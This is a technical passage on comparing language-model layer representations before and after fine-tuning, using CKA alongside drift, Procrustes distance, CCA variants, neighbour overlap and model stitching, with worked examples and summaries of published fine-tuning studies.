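*All Bark and No Bite* (2021) found that a handful of features dominated the cosine similarity between word representations in transformers, and proposed standardising every feature by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. However, this gives noisy features the same variance as informative ones, and CKA then changes if the representations are rotated before standardising. Standardising each checkpoint separately also erases any change in a feature's scale that fine-tuning caused. Dividing both checkpoints by the anchor's standard deviations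 preserves these changes, so a feature that tripled in scale is still three times as large.

Clipping extreme values is a milder option. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* limited the five highest-variance features to within three standard deviations of the mean. This works well for features that vary widely across many tokens but poorly for massive activations, because the outlier inflates the standard deviation used to clip it. If one row in 1,000 has a value of 3,000 and the rest are near zero, the standard deviation is about 95, so the clipped value is still just under 290. A limit based on the median and the typical distance from it would avoid this.

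The most direct remedy is to delete the dominant features. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026), which uses CKA to compare a language model's responses to clean and altered text, ranks features by their variance on the clean text and removes the top five from both matrices. For fine-tuning, it is better to take the top features of each checkpoint and remove all of them from both, because ranking only on the anchor, the equivalent of the paper's method, would leave in any outliers that fine-tuning had created.

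Removing principal components instead of features also eliminates a dominant direction that is spread over many features. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) does this before comparing language models with brain recordings, to test whether a few axes are responsible for the result. The number of components to remove is a matter of judgement. *All Bark and No Bite* describes an earlier proposal to remove one component for every hundred features, or about 41 for a layer with 4,096. That could be far too many for CKA. The image classifiers that Kornblith and colleagues compared shared only about ten dimensions in the layer before the output, so removing 41 components would probably have deleted everything they had in common.

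A model may still need features that are removed before computing CKA. When Yang and colleagues excluded the massive dimensions from their small model's training objective, its mathematics score fell from 11.3 to 5.6. CKA computed without the dominant features measures the similarity of the remaining ones, and it belongs beside the ordinary CKA score.

### Diagnostics before trusting a score

The quickest check is to plot the lengths of the centred rows on a logarithmic scale, for each layer of both checkpoints. The ratio of the longest row to the median can then be compared with the rule of thumb above, which gives about 10 for 1,000 inputs and 32 for 10,000 at an effective dimension of 100. Groups of similar outliers dominate CKA at much lower ratios. The plot should also label first tokens, delimiters and chat-template markers, which are the most likely outliers.

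The next check is how much of the score depends on the largest direction. The usual figure, the top eigenvalue's share of the variance, understates this because CKA uses squared eigenvalues. The more relevant figure is

$$\frac{\lambda_1^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2},$$

computed for each checkpoint. For the layer with one direction of variance 49 and 99 of variance 1, the top direction has 33% of the variance but 96% of the weight. If the figure is above about a half in both checkpoints, the score mainly reports whether their top directions agree, and it is worth recomputing without them. If it is high in only one checkpoint, a low score may mean only that one direction grew.

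Leave-one-out scores show which inputs most affect CKA. The researcher removes one input from both matrices, centres them again, recomputes CKA, and repeats this for every input. In the example with one outlier among 1,000 inputs, removing the outlier raises the score from 0.01 to 1, while removing any other input barely changes it. Applying the same procedure to columns finds dominant features.

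Removing inputs one at a time fails when the outliers resemble each other. If 500 first tokens dominate the score, removing one leaves 499, so the score hardly changes. Nguyen and colleagues used a method that works better in this case. They ranked the inputs by the size of their projection on the first principal component and removed the top 1%, then the top 10%. For fine-tuning, the ranking should cover both checkpoints. If the score changes sharply, the next step is to check whether the removed inputs are artefacts of the tokeniser and template or texts that the comparison should include.

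## Adding a second measure

CKA stays the same when a layer's representations are rotated, shifted or uniformly rescaled, and it depends mostly on the few directions with the most variance. A second measure helps if it responds to a change that CKA doesn't detect, or stays constant under a change that lowers CKA. Comparing the two scores narrows down what kind of change fine-tuning caused.

### Movement in the layer's own coordinates

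Direct drift compares each input's activation vector before fine-tuning, $x_i$, with its vector afterwards, $y_i$, coordinate by coordinate. Researchers usually report the cosine for each input and the relative root-mean-square change over all inputs:

$$c_i=\frac{x_i^\top y_i}{\|x_i\|\,\|y_i\|},\qquad r=\frac{\|Y-X\|_F}{\|X\|_F}.$$

The cosine depends only on direction, while the relative change also depends on length. Wu (2026), in *Representation Drift in Continual Learning*, separates the two effects with an exact identity. If fine-tuning multiplies an input's length by $\rho$ and the cosine is $c$, then

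$$\frac{\|y-x\|^2}{\|x\|^2}=(\rho-1)^2+2\rho(1-c).$$

The first term is the change in length and the second is the change in direction. The earlier example rotated four points by 90 degrees and doubled their lengths, so every cosine is 0 and $\rho$ is 2. The squared change is therefore 1 + 4 = 5, which gives a relative change of √5, or 224%.

Direct drift is the natural measure when later layers keep their weights. For example, a language model's output layer scores each token by taking the dot product of the layer's input vector $h$ and that token's weights. If fine-tuning changes $h$ to $h'$ but leaves this layer alone, the gap between the scores of tokens $a$ and $b$ changes by exactly $(u_a-u_b)^\top(h'-h)$, where $u_a$ and $u_b$ are their weights. A rotation of $h$ can therefore change the model's answer while CKA stays at 1. The amount of drift alone doesn't determine the effect, though,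 because even a large movement perpendicular to $u_a-u_b$ doesn't affect the choice between those two tokens.

A large offset that all inputs share can hide direct drift. If both the original points and the rotated, doubled ones were shifted by (10, 0), every cosine would be above 0.98 and the relative change would be 22% instead of 224%. Subtracting the anchor's column means from both matrices removes the shared offset but keeps any shift that fine-tuning caused. The pooled ratio $r$ also gives most weight to the longest vectors, so first tokens with massive activations can dominate it. The median of the per-input changes is a useful check.

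It also helps to split the movement into a shift common to all inputs and a remainder. If $d_i=y_i-x_i$ and $\bar d$ is the average of these differences, then

$$\sum_i\|d_i\|^2=n\|\bar d\|^2+\sum_i\|d_i-\bar d\|^2 .$$

CKA ignores the common shift completely, so only the remainder can lower it.

### What remains after the best rotation

Procrustes distance measures how far apart two representations are after the best rotation or reflection of one onto the other. The usual version first centres both matrices and divides each by its Frobenius norm. With $\hat X$ and $\hat Y$ for the results, the distance is

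$$d_P=\min_{Q}\|\hat XQ-\hat Y\|_F=\sqrt{2-2\|\hat X^\top\hat Y\|_*},$$

where $Q$ ranges over orthogonal matrices and the nuclear norm $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the sum of a matrix's singular values. The distance is 0 for identical geometry and at most √2, or about 1.41. The table applies all four measures to the four points.

| Change to the four points | CKA | Mean cosine | Relative change | Procrustes distance |
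|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate by 90 degrees and double | 1 | 0 | 224% | 0 |
| Shift every point by (5, 0) | 1 | 0.10 | 500% | 0 |
| Stretch the first feature threefold | 0.78 | 1 | 141% | 0.46 |

A large direct drift with a Procrustes distance near 0 means the layer has only rotated, shifted or changed size. The stretch gives the opposite pattern when drift is measured by cosine. These points lie on the axes, so the stretch changes only their lengths and their cosines stay at 1. A point at (1, 1) would move to (3, 1), and the cosine between the two positions would be 0.89.

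Procrustes distance and CKA ignore the same transformations, but they weight directions differently. CKA's numerator is the sum of the squared singular values of $X^\top Y$, whereas Procrustes distance uses the singular values themselves, so large directions dominate the distance less than they dominate CKA. In the earlier example, a layer has one direction of variance 100 and 99 directions of variance 1, and fine-tuning replaces all 99 small ones. CKA is 0.99, but the Procrustes distance is about 1.0, well over half of its maximum. Procrustes distance is therefore a useful second measure when one direction dominates CKA.

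Like standard CKA, the second measure is biased when there are few inputs. With 290 inputs and 4,096 random features, two unrelated representations have a distance of only about 0.2, because a rotation in so many dimensions can bring almost any two small sets of points close together. The shuffled control reveals this bias in both measures.

Another version skips the division by the Frobenius norm, so it counts uniform growth as a change. For the rotated and doubled points, it gives 2 instead of 0. Which version to use depends on whether the user considers a larger copy of a layer to be the same layer.

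### Seven rounds of continual training

Wu's study gives a striking example of disagreement between CKA and direct drift. Wu trained a 48-layer language model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, on seven tasks in succession. Each task was to produce inflected word forms in a different language, starting with Northern Sami and ending with Amharic. Three arms of the experiment used the same 5,000 examples per task but stored the new knowledge in different places:

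- **N-gram memory.** The model has a built-in table of 320 million rows, which it looks up by short sequences of two or three tokens. Wu trained only the rows that the current task's text addressed and froze everything else.
- **Shared LoRA.** Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weight matrices and trains a small addition to each. One set of additions continued training through all seven tasks.
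- **Merged LoRA.** Each task got a new set of additions, which Wu merged permanently into the weights before the next task.

After each round, Wu ran the model on 128 mathematics problems and 64 programming problems, none of them from the training tasks. The table compares the final model with the original. The representation is the vector that enters the output layer at the last token of the prompt. The output layer stayed frozen in every arm. The loss is higher when the model assigns a lower probability to the text of a reference solution, so a negative change is an improvement.

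| Arm | Inputs | CKA | Mean cosine | Relative change | Change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-gram memory | Mathematics | 0.63 | 0.97 | 26% | −0.01 |
| N-gram memory | Code | 0.99 | 0.99 | 15% | −0.00 |
| Shared LoRA | Mathematics | 0.37 | 0.45 | 97% | −0.10 |
| Shared LoRA | Code | 0.90 | 0.93 | 39% | +0.08 |
| Merged LoRA | Mathematics | 0.13 | 0.79 | 64% | −0.09 |
| Merged LoRA | Code | 0.91 | 0.94 | 35% | +0.02 |

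On mathematics, the merged arm had by far the lowest CKA, although the shared arm had moved 50% further. A user would conclude that merged LoRA had changed the model most if they had only the CKA scores, but would pick shared LoRA if they had only the direct drift. Small-sample bias can't explain the 0.13, because that bias raises CKA.

How evenly the problems moved may explain the difference in scores. In the shared arm, the median problem moved by 98% of its original length and the 95th percentile was 105%, so most problems moved by similar amounts. In the merged arm, the median was 53% and the 95th percentile was 114%. If the shared arm's problems moved mostly in the same direction, centring would have removed much of that movement. The merged arm's uneven movement would have changed the problems' positions relative to one another. Wu did not separate the common shift from the rest of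 the movement, so this is only a plausible explanation. A few extreme problems could also have lowered the merged arm's score.

Neither measure predicted the shared arm's drop in accuracy on mathematics. Its representations changed most there, and its loss on the reference solutions improved most. But when the models wrote their own solutions, the shared arm's score fell from 71 to 32 correct answers out of 128. The merged arm's score rose to 94, and the N-gram arm got 68.

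Wu attributes most of these swings to final answers that the scoring program couldn't parse. There were 56 of these for the original model, 96 for the shared arm and 33 for the merged arm. In every arm, at most one parsable answer was wrong. This doesn't prove that mathematical ability was unchanged, because the problems with unparsable answers may have been harder, but format and failure to finish clearly account for much of the difference. The arm with the lowest CKA scored best, but possibly for reasons that have little to do with mathematics.

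The three arms also drifted differently over time. The N-gram arm's drift on mathematics reached 25% after the first task and stayed between 21% and 26% after that. The shared arm's drift rose from 46% to 97%, with a dip in the middle, and the merged arm's rose from 45% to a peak of 76% in round five before falling to 64%. The N-gram arm changed in every round, but the changes largely cancelled out. Its final squared drift was 15% of the sum of the squared changes in each round, compared with 56% for shared LoRA and 41% for merged LoRA.

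The N-gram arm looked much less stable when Wu changed the inputs and the anchor. For each task except the last, Wu used the checkpoint saved just after the model had learned that task as the anchor, and measured later drift on held-out inputs from the same task. On average, the N-gram and shared arms drifted about equally (39% and 38%), and the merged arm drifted less (30%). The loss on those tasks rose by 0.31 in the N-gram arm, 0.30 in the shared arm and 0.16 in the merged arm.

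Across the 18 combinations of task and arm, this drift had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the rise in loss. The correlation was 0.71 in a separate, differently configured run on Llama-3-8B. The 18 points share tasks and arms, so they are weaker evidence than 18 independent experiments. They still support choosing inputs and an anchor that match the ability being studied, because drift on the general problems did not rank the arms by how much they forgot.

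The N-gram arm also had less to forget on the harder languages. It initially solved 13 of the 64 Northern Sami test items, compared with 31 or 32 for the LoRA arms. The main experiment used a single training seed and one task order, so another run could change the ranking of the arms. However, the disagreement between CKA and direct drift doesn't depend on that ranking, because both measures compared the same two sets of activations.

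### Local neighbours

Neighbour overlap measures whether each input keeps the same closest companions. If $N_k^X(i)$ is the set of the $k$ inputs closest to input $i$ in the anchor, and $N_k^Y(i)$ is the same set after fine-tuning, the overlap is

$$\frac{1}{nk}\sum_{i=1}^n\left|N_k^X(i)\cap N_k^Y(i)\right|.$$

The main practical advantage of nearest-neighbour overlap is that it gives a score for each input. If the overlap is 0.9 on average but close to zero for legal questions, the user knows to examine those questions. A related measure, Jaccard similarity, divides the number of shared neighbours by the number of distinct neighbours in the two sets combined.

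Shi and colleagues show that the chance score is $k/(n-1)$ whatever the effective dimension, so layers are easier to compare than with standard CKA. But the overlap depends heavily on the number of inputs. With $k$ fixed, adding inputs brings the nearest neighbours closer, which makes the test finer. For pairs of vision and language models, Shi and colleagues found that the median overlap at $k=10$ fell from 0.091 with 256 images to 0.0085 with 16,384. When they kept $k/n$ fixed, the medians for $k=10$ and $k=100$ agreed to within 4%. A user who changes the number of reference inputs should therefore change $k$ in proportion.

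CKNNA, a local version of CKA, also considers how similar the neighbours are. It keeps only the entries of the centred Gram matrices for pairs that are neighbours in both representations. With $\alpha_{ij}=1$ for those pairs and 0 for all others,

$$\text{CKNNA}=\frac{\sum_{ij}\alpha_{ij}\bar K_{ij}\bar L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{ij}\alpha_{ij}\bar K_{ij}^2\;\sum_{ij}\alpha_{ij}\bar L_{ij}^2}},$$

where $\bar K$ and $\bar L$ are the centred Gram matrices. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, used CKNNA to compare two ways of fine-tuning a language model. One was supervised fine-tuning on example answers, and the other was reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own correct answers. They chose models with similar accuracy on the new task and used random Wikipedia paragraphs as reference inputs. Similarity to the original model was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56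 after supervised fine-tuning. The text calls these scores CKNNA but the caption of the plot calls them CKA, which matters to anyone comparing them with CKA scores from elsewhere.

The formula as printed applies the same mask to all three sums, so a pair that stops being neighbours disappears from the denominator as well as the numerator. The score could therefore be high even if fine-tuning broke up most neighbourhoods, as long as the few surviving pairs kept similar values. If each sum in the denominator instead covers all the neighbours in its own representation, lost neighbours lower the score. Reporting the plain overlap next to CKNNA also reveals the problem.

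### The same order of distances with a different CKA

The pairwise distances in two representations can have the same order even when CKA is below 1. Suppose the anchor places four inputs on a line at 0, 1, 3 and 7, and fine-tuning moves the last one to 100. The six distances keep their order, so every input has the same neighbours as before. CKA is nevertheless 0.86, because it depends on the relative sizes of the distances.

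Shi and colleagues prove that the gap can be far larger. They take a Gram matrix whose diagonal entries are all 1, as it is when every vector has unit length, and replace each similarity $s$ with $\exp(-\beta(1-s))$. This function always increases with $s$, so it preserves the order of all distances. When $\beta$ is close to zero, CKA with the original is close to 1. As $\beta$ grows, every similarity between different inputs shrinks towards zero and the inputs become almost equally far apart. CKA then approaches

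$$\sqrt{\frac{\text{PR}_X}{n-1}},$$

where $\text{PR}_X$ is the original representation's participation ratio. With a ratio of 50 and 1,000 inputs, the limit is 0.22, although neighbour overlap is still exactly 1.

Fine-tuning often changes the training objective, which could plausibly have this kind of effect. In a simplified theoretical model, Shi and colleagues show that two learners with different contrastive objectives (which train a model to place related inputs close together) eventually produce distances that have the same order but different relative sizes.

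Shi and colleagues then looked for this effect in 136 pairs of real vision and language models and found almost none. After they allowed for a linear relation between the squared distances in the two models, a more flexible order-preserving curve typically explained only about 0.1% of the discrepancy. None of the pairs consisted of a model and its fine-tuned version, so how common the effect is in fine-tuning remains unknown. A user can check for it by computing neighbour overlap or one of the ordinal indices from the previous section. If CKA is low but the ordinal score is near 1, fine-tuning stretched or compressed the distances without reordering them.

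### Shared subspaces

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) can test whether two layers share a subspace. It gives a list of correlations $\rho_1\ge\rho_2\ge\dots$ between matched combinations of features in the two layers. Two common variants summarise this list differently.

SVCCA averages the correlations after its variance cut-off, which usually removes principal components with less than 1% of the variance. Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) keeps all the components and takes a weighted average:

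$$\text{PWCCA}=\frac{\sum_i\alpha_i\rho_i}{\sum_i\alpha_i},\qquad \alpha_i=\sum_j|\langle h_i,x_{\cdot j}\rangle| .$$

Here $h_i$ lists the values of the $i$-th combination on every input, and $x_{\cdot j}$ is the $j$-th feature of $X$. A combination gets more weight if it accounts for more of the features of $X$. The weights come from $X$ only, so swapping the two representations can change the score. If $X$ is the anchor, PWCCA measures how well fine-tuning preserves the most heavily weighted directions in the original layer.

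These variants are useful when CKA has fallen and the user suspects that fine-tuning only rescaled some directions. SVCCA can fail in this case, though, because of its cut-off. In the earlier example with inputs at (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 0.1) and (0, −0.1), shrinking the first feature tenfold and enlarging the second tenfold lowered CKA to 0.02. Plain CCA and PWCCA both give 1. But the smaller feature has just under 1% of the variance in each version, so SVCCA keeps only the first feature of the anchor and only the second feature of the fine-tuned layer. These two features are uncorrelated, so SVCCA gives 0.

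PWCCA avoids the cut-off but, like plain CCA, needs many more inputs than features. Keeping a fixed number of principal components is a reasonable compromise. With 50 components from each representation and 10,000 inputs, the average squared correlation expected by chance is about 0.005. Repeating the calculation with 25 and 100 components shows whether the result depends on the number of components kept.

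### Joining the layers of two models

Model stitching, which Csiszárik and colleagues used on image networks, tests whether one model's later layers can work with another model's earlier ones. For fine-tuning, a researcher can run an input through the tuned model up to layer $l$, apply a map $T$, and pass the result to the anchor's remaining layers:

$$f_{\text{stitched}}=f^{\text{anchor}}_{>l}\circ T\circ f^{\text{tuned}}_{\le l}.$$

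All the original weights stay frozen, and the researcher compares the stitched model's accuracy with that of the anchor.

An anchor and its fine-tuned version share coordinates, so the researcher can first stitch them together without fitting a map. If the stitched model works when $T$ leaves the activations unchanged, the anchor's later layers can already use the new representation. If it fails, the researcher can allow $T$ to be a rotation with uniform scaling, and then any linear map. The simplest map that restores accuracy shows what kind of change separates the two models. For the rotated and doubled points, a direct connection would give the next layer the wrong values, but rotating the points back and halving them would restore the original values exactly.

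Stitching tests the model's function more directly than any geometric score, but its results need careful interpretation. A map trained on the task's labels can learn part of the task by itself, especially if it has millions of weights. Fitting $T$ to reproduce the anchor's activations, without labels, reduces this risk. Another control is to stitch in the early layers of an untrained network, where high accuracy would mean that the map or the later layers were responsible for most of the performance. The test also covers only the task that the researcher measures, so a stitched model that still classifies film reviews correctly may have lost the ability to translate.

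### No measure wins everywhere

In *ReSi*, Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2025) tested 24 similarity measures on language, vision and graph models, using 14 architectures and seven datasets. Two of their six tests compared similarity scores with differences in the models' accuracy and predictions. For three others, they trained groups of models under different conditions, such as randomised labels or artificial clues that give away the answer, and checked whether models from the same group scored as more similar. The last test checked whether layers further apart in a network scored as less similar.

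No measure did best in all three domains. CKA ranked first for language models, eighth for vision models and eleventh for graph models. Jaccard similarity was the best overall choice for vision, and neighbour-based measures did well on graphs. Procrustes distance ranked in the top half in all three, while SVCCA did not stand out.

CKA did best for language models but also had clear weaknesses. For BERT classifiers trained on film reviews, it scored 0.59 at separating models by how many of their training labels were random, where 1 is perfect. The average cosine between inputs after the best rotation scored 0.99. At detecting which models relied on artificial clues, CKA scored 0.38 and three neighbour-based measures scored 0.64. Normalisation also affected results on the random-label test, where Procrustes distance scored 0.49 when both matrices had unit norm and 0.86 when they kept their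 original size.

These results are a fair reason to start with CKA for language models, but they don't show which measure is best for fine-tuning. Klabunde and colleagues compared classifiers with one another, mostly at the last hidden layer, rather than with their starting checkpoints. Every alignment measure in the benchmark also first fits a rotation, a matching of neurons or some other map, so the benchmark doesn't test measuring drift directly, without fitting a map.

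The best companion depends on what the user wants to find out:

| Question | Measure | Changes that leave it the same |
|---|---|---|
| Has the layer moved in its own coordinates? | Relative change, with per-input cosine | None for relative change; changes of length for cosine |
| Has the overall arrangement of the inputs changed? | Linear CKA | Rotation, shift, uniform scaling |
| What difference remains after rotation? | Procrustes distance | Rotation, shift and, if normalised, uniform scaling |
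| Have local neighbours changed? | Neighbour overlap, with CKNNA | For overlap, any change that keeps each input's neighbours |
| Has the order of distances changed? | Triplet or quadruplet index | Stretching or compression that keeps the order |
| Is the subspace shared? | SVCCA or PWCCA | Rescaling of directions, unless SVCCA's cut-off removes them |
| Can the anchor's later layers use the new output? | Model stitching | Any change that the chosen map can undo |

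## Comparing layers before and after training

Researchers plot layer-wise CKA in two ways. A depth profile compares each layer of the fine-tuned model with the same layer of the model before fine-tuning, which gives one curve. A heatmap compares every layer of one model with every layer of the other, which gives a grid of scores.

### Drawing and reading a depth profile

A depth profile is a plot of the CKA between $X_l$ and $Y_l$ for each layer $l$ against $l/L$, where $L$ is the number of layers. Dividing by $L$ puts models with different numbers of layers on the same axis. If most scores are above 0.95, plotting 1 − CKA on a logarithmic scale makes the differences between them easier to see.

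Activations should come from the same point in each block, which is easy to get wrong at the last layer. The Transformers library returns GPT-2's last layer after a final normalisation step that isn't applied to the earlier layers. That step rescales the features, so it can produce a jump at the end of the curve.

A falling curve means that the fine-tuned model arranges the inputs much as the anchor does in the early layers and less so in the later ones. It doesn't show that the later layers' weights changed more. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so a change made by layer 3 stays in the sum at later layers unless one of them cancels it. The later layers also receive different inputs, so their outputs can change even if their weights don't. If fine-tuning altered only layer 3 of a 12-layer model, CKA would be 1 up to layer 2 and could be lower at every layer from 3 to 12.

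In one run on BERT-base, Billa (2026), in *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*, froze the lower half of the layers, yet the Procrustes distance from the anchor was 0.06 at a depth of 10% and 0.08 at 25%. The change probably came from the embeddings (the token vectors that enter the first layer), which were apparently still training.

Later layers can also raise CKA without removing an early change. Suppose fine-tuning adds variation in new directions at layer 3. This variation is unrelated to the existing variation but has the same total variance, spread evenly over the same number of directions. CKA at that layer is 0.71. If later layers triple the variance that the two models share and leave the new variation alone, CKA rises to 0.95. The change from layer 3 remains, so a dip and recovery in CKA doesn't mean that later layers undid the change.

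To see what a layer's own weights contributed, a researcher can give both versions of the layer the same input. If $g_l(X)$ is what layer $l$ adds to the stream when it receives $X$, the comparison is

$$\text{CKA}\big(g_l^{\text{anchor}}(X_{l-1}),\; g_l^{\text{tuned}}(X_{l-1})\big),$$

where $X_{l-1}$ comes from the anchor in both cases. Only a change in layer $l$'s weights can lower this score. Plotted beside the ordinary depth profile, it separates new changes from inherited ones.

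### Reading a heatmap

A heatmap puts the anchor's layers on one axis and the fine-tuned model's layers on the other. Here is an invented example with four layers:

| | Tuned 1 | Tuned 2 | Tuned 3 | Tuned 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor 1 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Anchor 2 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.35 |
| Anchor 3 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.41 |
| Anchor 4 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.44 |

The diagonal of the grid (0.99, 0.97, 0.78, 0.44) is the depth profile. The off-diagonal scores show that its two low values have different explanations. The tuned model's third layer closely matches the anchor's second layer, so it seems to no longer make the rearrangement that the anchor's third layer makes. The tuned model's fourth layer doesn't resemble any of the anchor's layers, so its arrangement is new.

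An off-diagonal match, where a tuned layer is most similar to a different-numbered layer of the original model, means little if the original model's layers are nearly identical to one another. If its layers 10 to 20 all have CKA scores of 0.98 with one another, it hardly matters whether tuned layer 20 matches original layer 14 slightly better than original layer 20. A researcher should therefore also plot the CKA scores between layers within each model.

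In those two heatmaps, a bright square block along the diagonal marks a run of layers that all arrange the inputs similarly. In the example, tuned layers 2 and 3 both resemble anchor layer 2, and because CKA is a cosine, their score with each other must be at least 0.83. The simplest interpretation is that the layers in a block add little to one another. But a few extreme inputs can also produce blocks, as Nguyen and colleagues found in image networks, so redrawing the heatmap without those inputs is a useful check.

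### Early findings with BERT and its relatives

The idea that fine-tuning mainly changes a language model's upper layers goes back to studies of BERT, a 2018 model that fills in missing words. Merchant and colleagues tracked BERT's representations in *What happens to BERT embeddings during fine-tuning?* (2020) and observed that later layers changed more. Durrani and colleagues reached a related conclusion in 2021 by training classifiers on the activations of three models. Billa summarises their finding as linguistic knowledge being distributed across the layers before fine-tuning and localised in the lower ones afterwards.

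Phang and colleagues drew CKA heatmaps for RoBERTa and ALBERT, two relatives of BERT, after fine-tuning on twelve language tasks. The heatmaps consistently showed one block of earlier layers and another of later layers, with strong similarity within each block and little between them. If the later layers really were so alike, the last few should be unnecessary. The researchers removed the top few layers without further training, and task performance did not suffer.

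This is one of the better checks on a CKA heatmap, because it tests a prediction about the model's output. However, it may depend on the kind of task. Phang and colleagues represented each text by the single vector that feeds the classifier. If a task has two labels and that vector contains little information besides the label, every text lies near one of two points. Any two such layers have a CKA close to 1, however far apart the points are. A block of similar late layers may therefore show only that the label is already determined, which would also explain why the remaining layers could be removed. A model that generates text has to keep far more information in its last layers.

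### Billa's 240 fine-tuning runs

Billa tested the upper-layer pattern more broadly, in 240 runs on 15 models. The main analysis covers nine models with 110 to 350 million parameters. Seven are transformers (BERT-base, BERT-large, RoBERTa, GPT-2 medium, OPT, Pythia and CodeGen), and two, Mamba and RWKV, process text with a running state instead of attention. Billa used six larger OPT and Pythia models, with up to 6.9 billion parameters, to check whether the pattern held at larger scale.

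Every run trained on Wikipedia sentences, but the objective varied. Some runs continued the model's original training, which was to predict the next token or fill in masked ones. Others used variants that hide whole spans, or contrastive objectives such as SimCSE, which trains a model to give similar vectors to two noisy versions of a sentence. Billa also varied the training method, for example by using LoRA or freezing some of the weights.

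For each run, Billa averaged the token vectors within each of 290 short mathematical and relational texts, at seven depths between 10% and 100% of the model. Billa measured change with Procrustes distance and 1 − CKA, then fitted a straight line to the seven values of each measure and took its slope. Both slopes were positive in 189 of the 190 runs with ordinary training methods, so change rose towards the output. The exception was a CodeGen run with slopes of −0.03 and −0.02. The ranking of the objectives on BERT-base stayed the same when Billa used 290 Wikipedia sentences instead.

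The slope can be positive even when an earlier layer changed more than the last one. When Pythia was trained on SimCSE, 1 − CKA was 0.02 at a depth of 10%, 0.92 at 40% and 0.35 at the last layer. The slope is still positive because the first value is so low. According to Billa's per-depth figures, the last layer had the largest CKA change in 177 of the 190 runs. Twelve of the 13 exceptions were Pythia or CodeGen runs.

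The paper cites the linear CKA of Kornblith and colleagues and doesn't mention debiasing, so it probably used the standard estimate. With 290 inputs, that estimate understates change, most of all in layers with a high effective dimension. If a middle layer has an effective dimension of 80 and the last layer has one of 5, a true change of 0.30 in both would appear as about 0.24 in the middle layer and 0.29 in the last. This bias could steepen a profile slightly, but it can't explain differences of ten times or more. A few entries also look like numerical failures. In two runs on BERT-large with the same objective, the last layer's Procrustes distance was 0.73 in both, but 1 − CKA was 0.50 in one and 1.00 in the other.

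### How much of the change is in the last layer

Billa also calculated the last layer's share of the total CKA change, summed over the seven depths. It was 98% for GPT-2 and 100% for OPT, compared with 47% for Pythia, 56% for CodeGen and 41% for BERT-base. Billa relates this to the structure of the transformer blocks. GPT-2 and OPT use sequential blocks, in which the perceptron receives the attention module's output. Pythia and CodeGen use parallel blocks, in which both modules receive the same input and the model adds their outputs.

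These shares depend heavily on the measure. In GPT-2's standard next-token run, the last layer accounted for 99% of the change by CKA but 62% by Procrustes distance. Part of the gap arises because 1 − CKA grows roughly with the square of the distance when the distance is small. Squaring the Procrustes distances before computing the shares raises the 62% to 93%.

Dominant directions probably explain some of the rest. In GPT-2's standard SimCSE run, the Procrustes distance at 90% depth was 0.36. If training had disturbed all directions equally, 1 − CKA would have been about 0.13, but it was 0.006. At the last layer the two measures agreed well. A few very large directions would produce this pattern if they kept CKA close to 1 until the final normalisation shrank them, but Billa doesn't say whether the last layer's activations were taken before or after that step. The 98% therefore doesn't mean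 that GPT-2's other layers barely changed.

The steepness of the profile depended on the training objective. Before any training, Billa measured how far each objective was from the original one by comparing the gradients they produced at the last layer. In eight of the nine models, more distant objectives tended to give steeper Procrustes slopes. On BERT-base, for example, the average slope was 0.26 for filling in masked words and 0.53 for SimCSE. Each model's correlation comes from only four or five objectives, so the agreement across models is more persuasive than any single correlation.

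Billa didn't test instruction tuning, and used only Procrustes distance to check the six larger models. Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, partly fill both gaps. They ran 1,000 inputs per dataset through the published base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral-7B and of OLMo2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. In OLMo2-32B, CKA stayed above 0.98 up to layer 56 and then fell to about 0.94 at the last layer. That is still a high score, although they call the fall a sharp drop, and it means that instruction tuning left the overall arrangement of these inputs largely intact even at the last layer.

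The average representation moved more noticeably. The shift was less than 1 unit in most layers but rose steeply over the last five, to a peak of more than 12. CKA is unaffected by such a shift. The activations also become much larger in the last layers, so the raw distance exaggerates how much more the average moved there than in earlier layers.

### Equalising the weight updates

Later layers might change more simply because training gives them larger updates. Billa tested this by rescaling every layer's update after each training step so that

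$$\frac{\|\Delta W_l\|}{\|W_l\|}=0.001$$

for all layers $l$. The direction of each update stayed the same, but every layer's weights now moved by the same proportion of their size. If unequal updates were the only cause of the rising profile, the slope should disappear. The table gives the Procrustes slopes under standard training and with equal updates. "Original objective" means masked-word prediction for BERT and next-token prediction for the others.

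| Model | Blocks | Original objective, standard | Original objective, equal | SimCSE, standard | SimCSE, equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | Sequential | 0.265 | 0.238 | 0.546 | 0.668 |
| OPT-125m | Sequential | 0.208 | 0.296 | 0.332 | −0.233 |
| GPT-2 medium | Sequential | 0.513 | 0.605 | 0.849 | −0.006 |
| Pythia-160m | Parallel | 0.131 | 0.000 | 0.418 | −0.106 |
| CodeGen-350M | Parallel | 0.272 | 0.160 | 0.397 | −0.146 |

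On next-token prediction, GPT-2's slope became steeper and Pythia's disappeared. CKA moved the same way, with a line through the CKA changes rising from about 0.37 to 0.48 for GPT-2 and falling from 0.04 to −0.08 for Pythia.

Pythia's layers changed by different amounts, even though its slope was zero. Its Procrustes distance was 0.37 at a depth of 10%, 0.96 at 40% and 0.48 at the last layer, so the middle changed most, which a straight line can't show. Anyone who reports a slope should therefore show the curve as well.

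Billa concludes that sequential blocks keep their rising profile under equal updates, while parallel blocks keep it only for objectives close to next-token prediction. The evidence for the claim about parallel blocks is weak and depends partly on a Pythia run with a slope of 0.018, which the paper counts as positive in one tally and omits from another. The distinction also failed to hold in larger models. With equal updates on next-token prediction, the slope was 0.099 for OPT-1.3B and 0.265 for Pythia-1.4B, the opposite order from the small models.

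The equal-update control also often changes the representations far more than standard training does, even though Billa chose the 0.001 to match the total change. Pythia's seven distances on next-token prediction add up to 4.96, compared with 0.98 under standard training. Because Procrustes distance has a maximum, a larger overall change can flatten a profile by itself.

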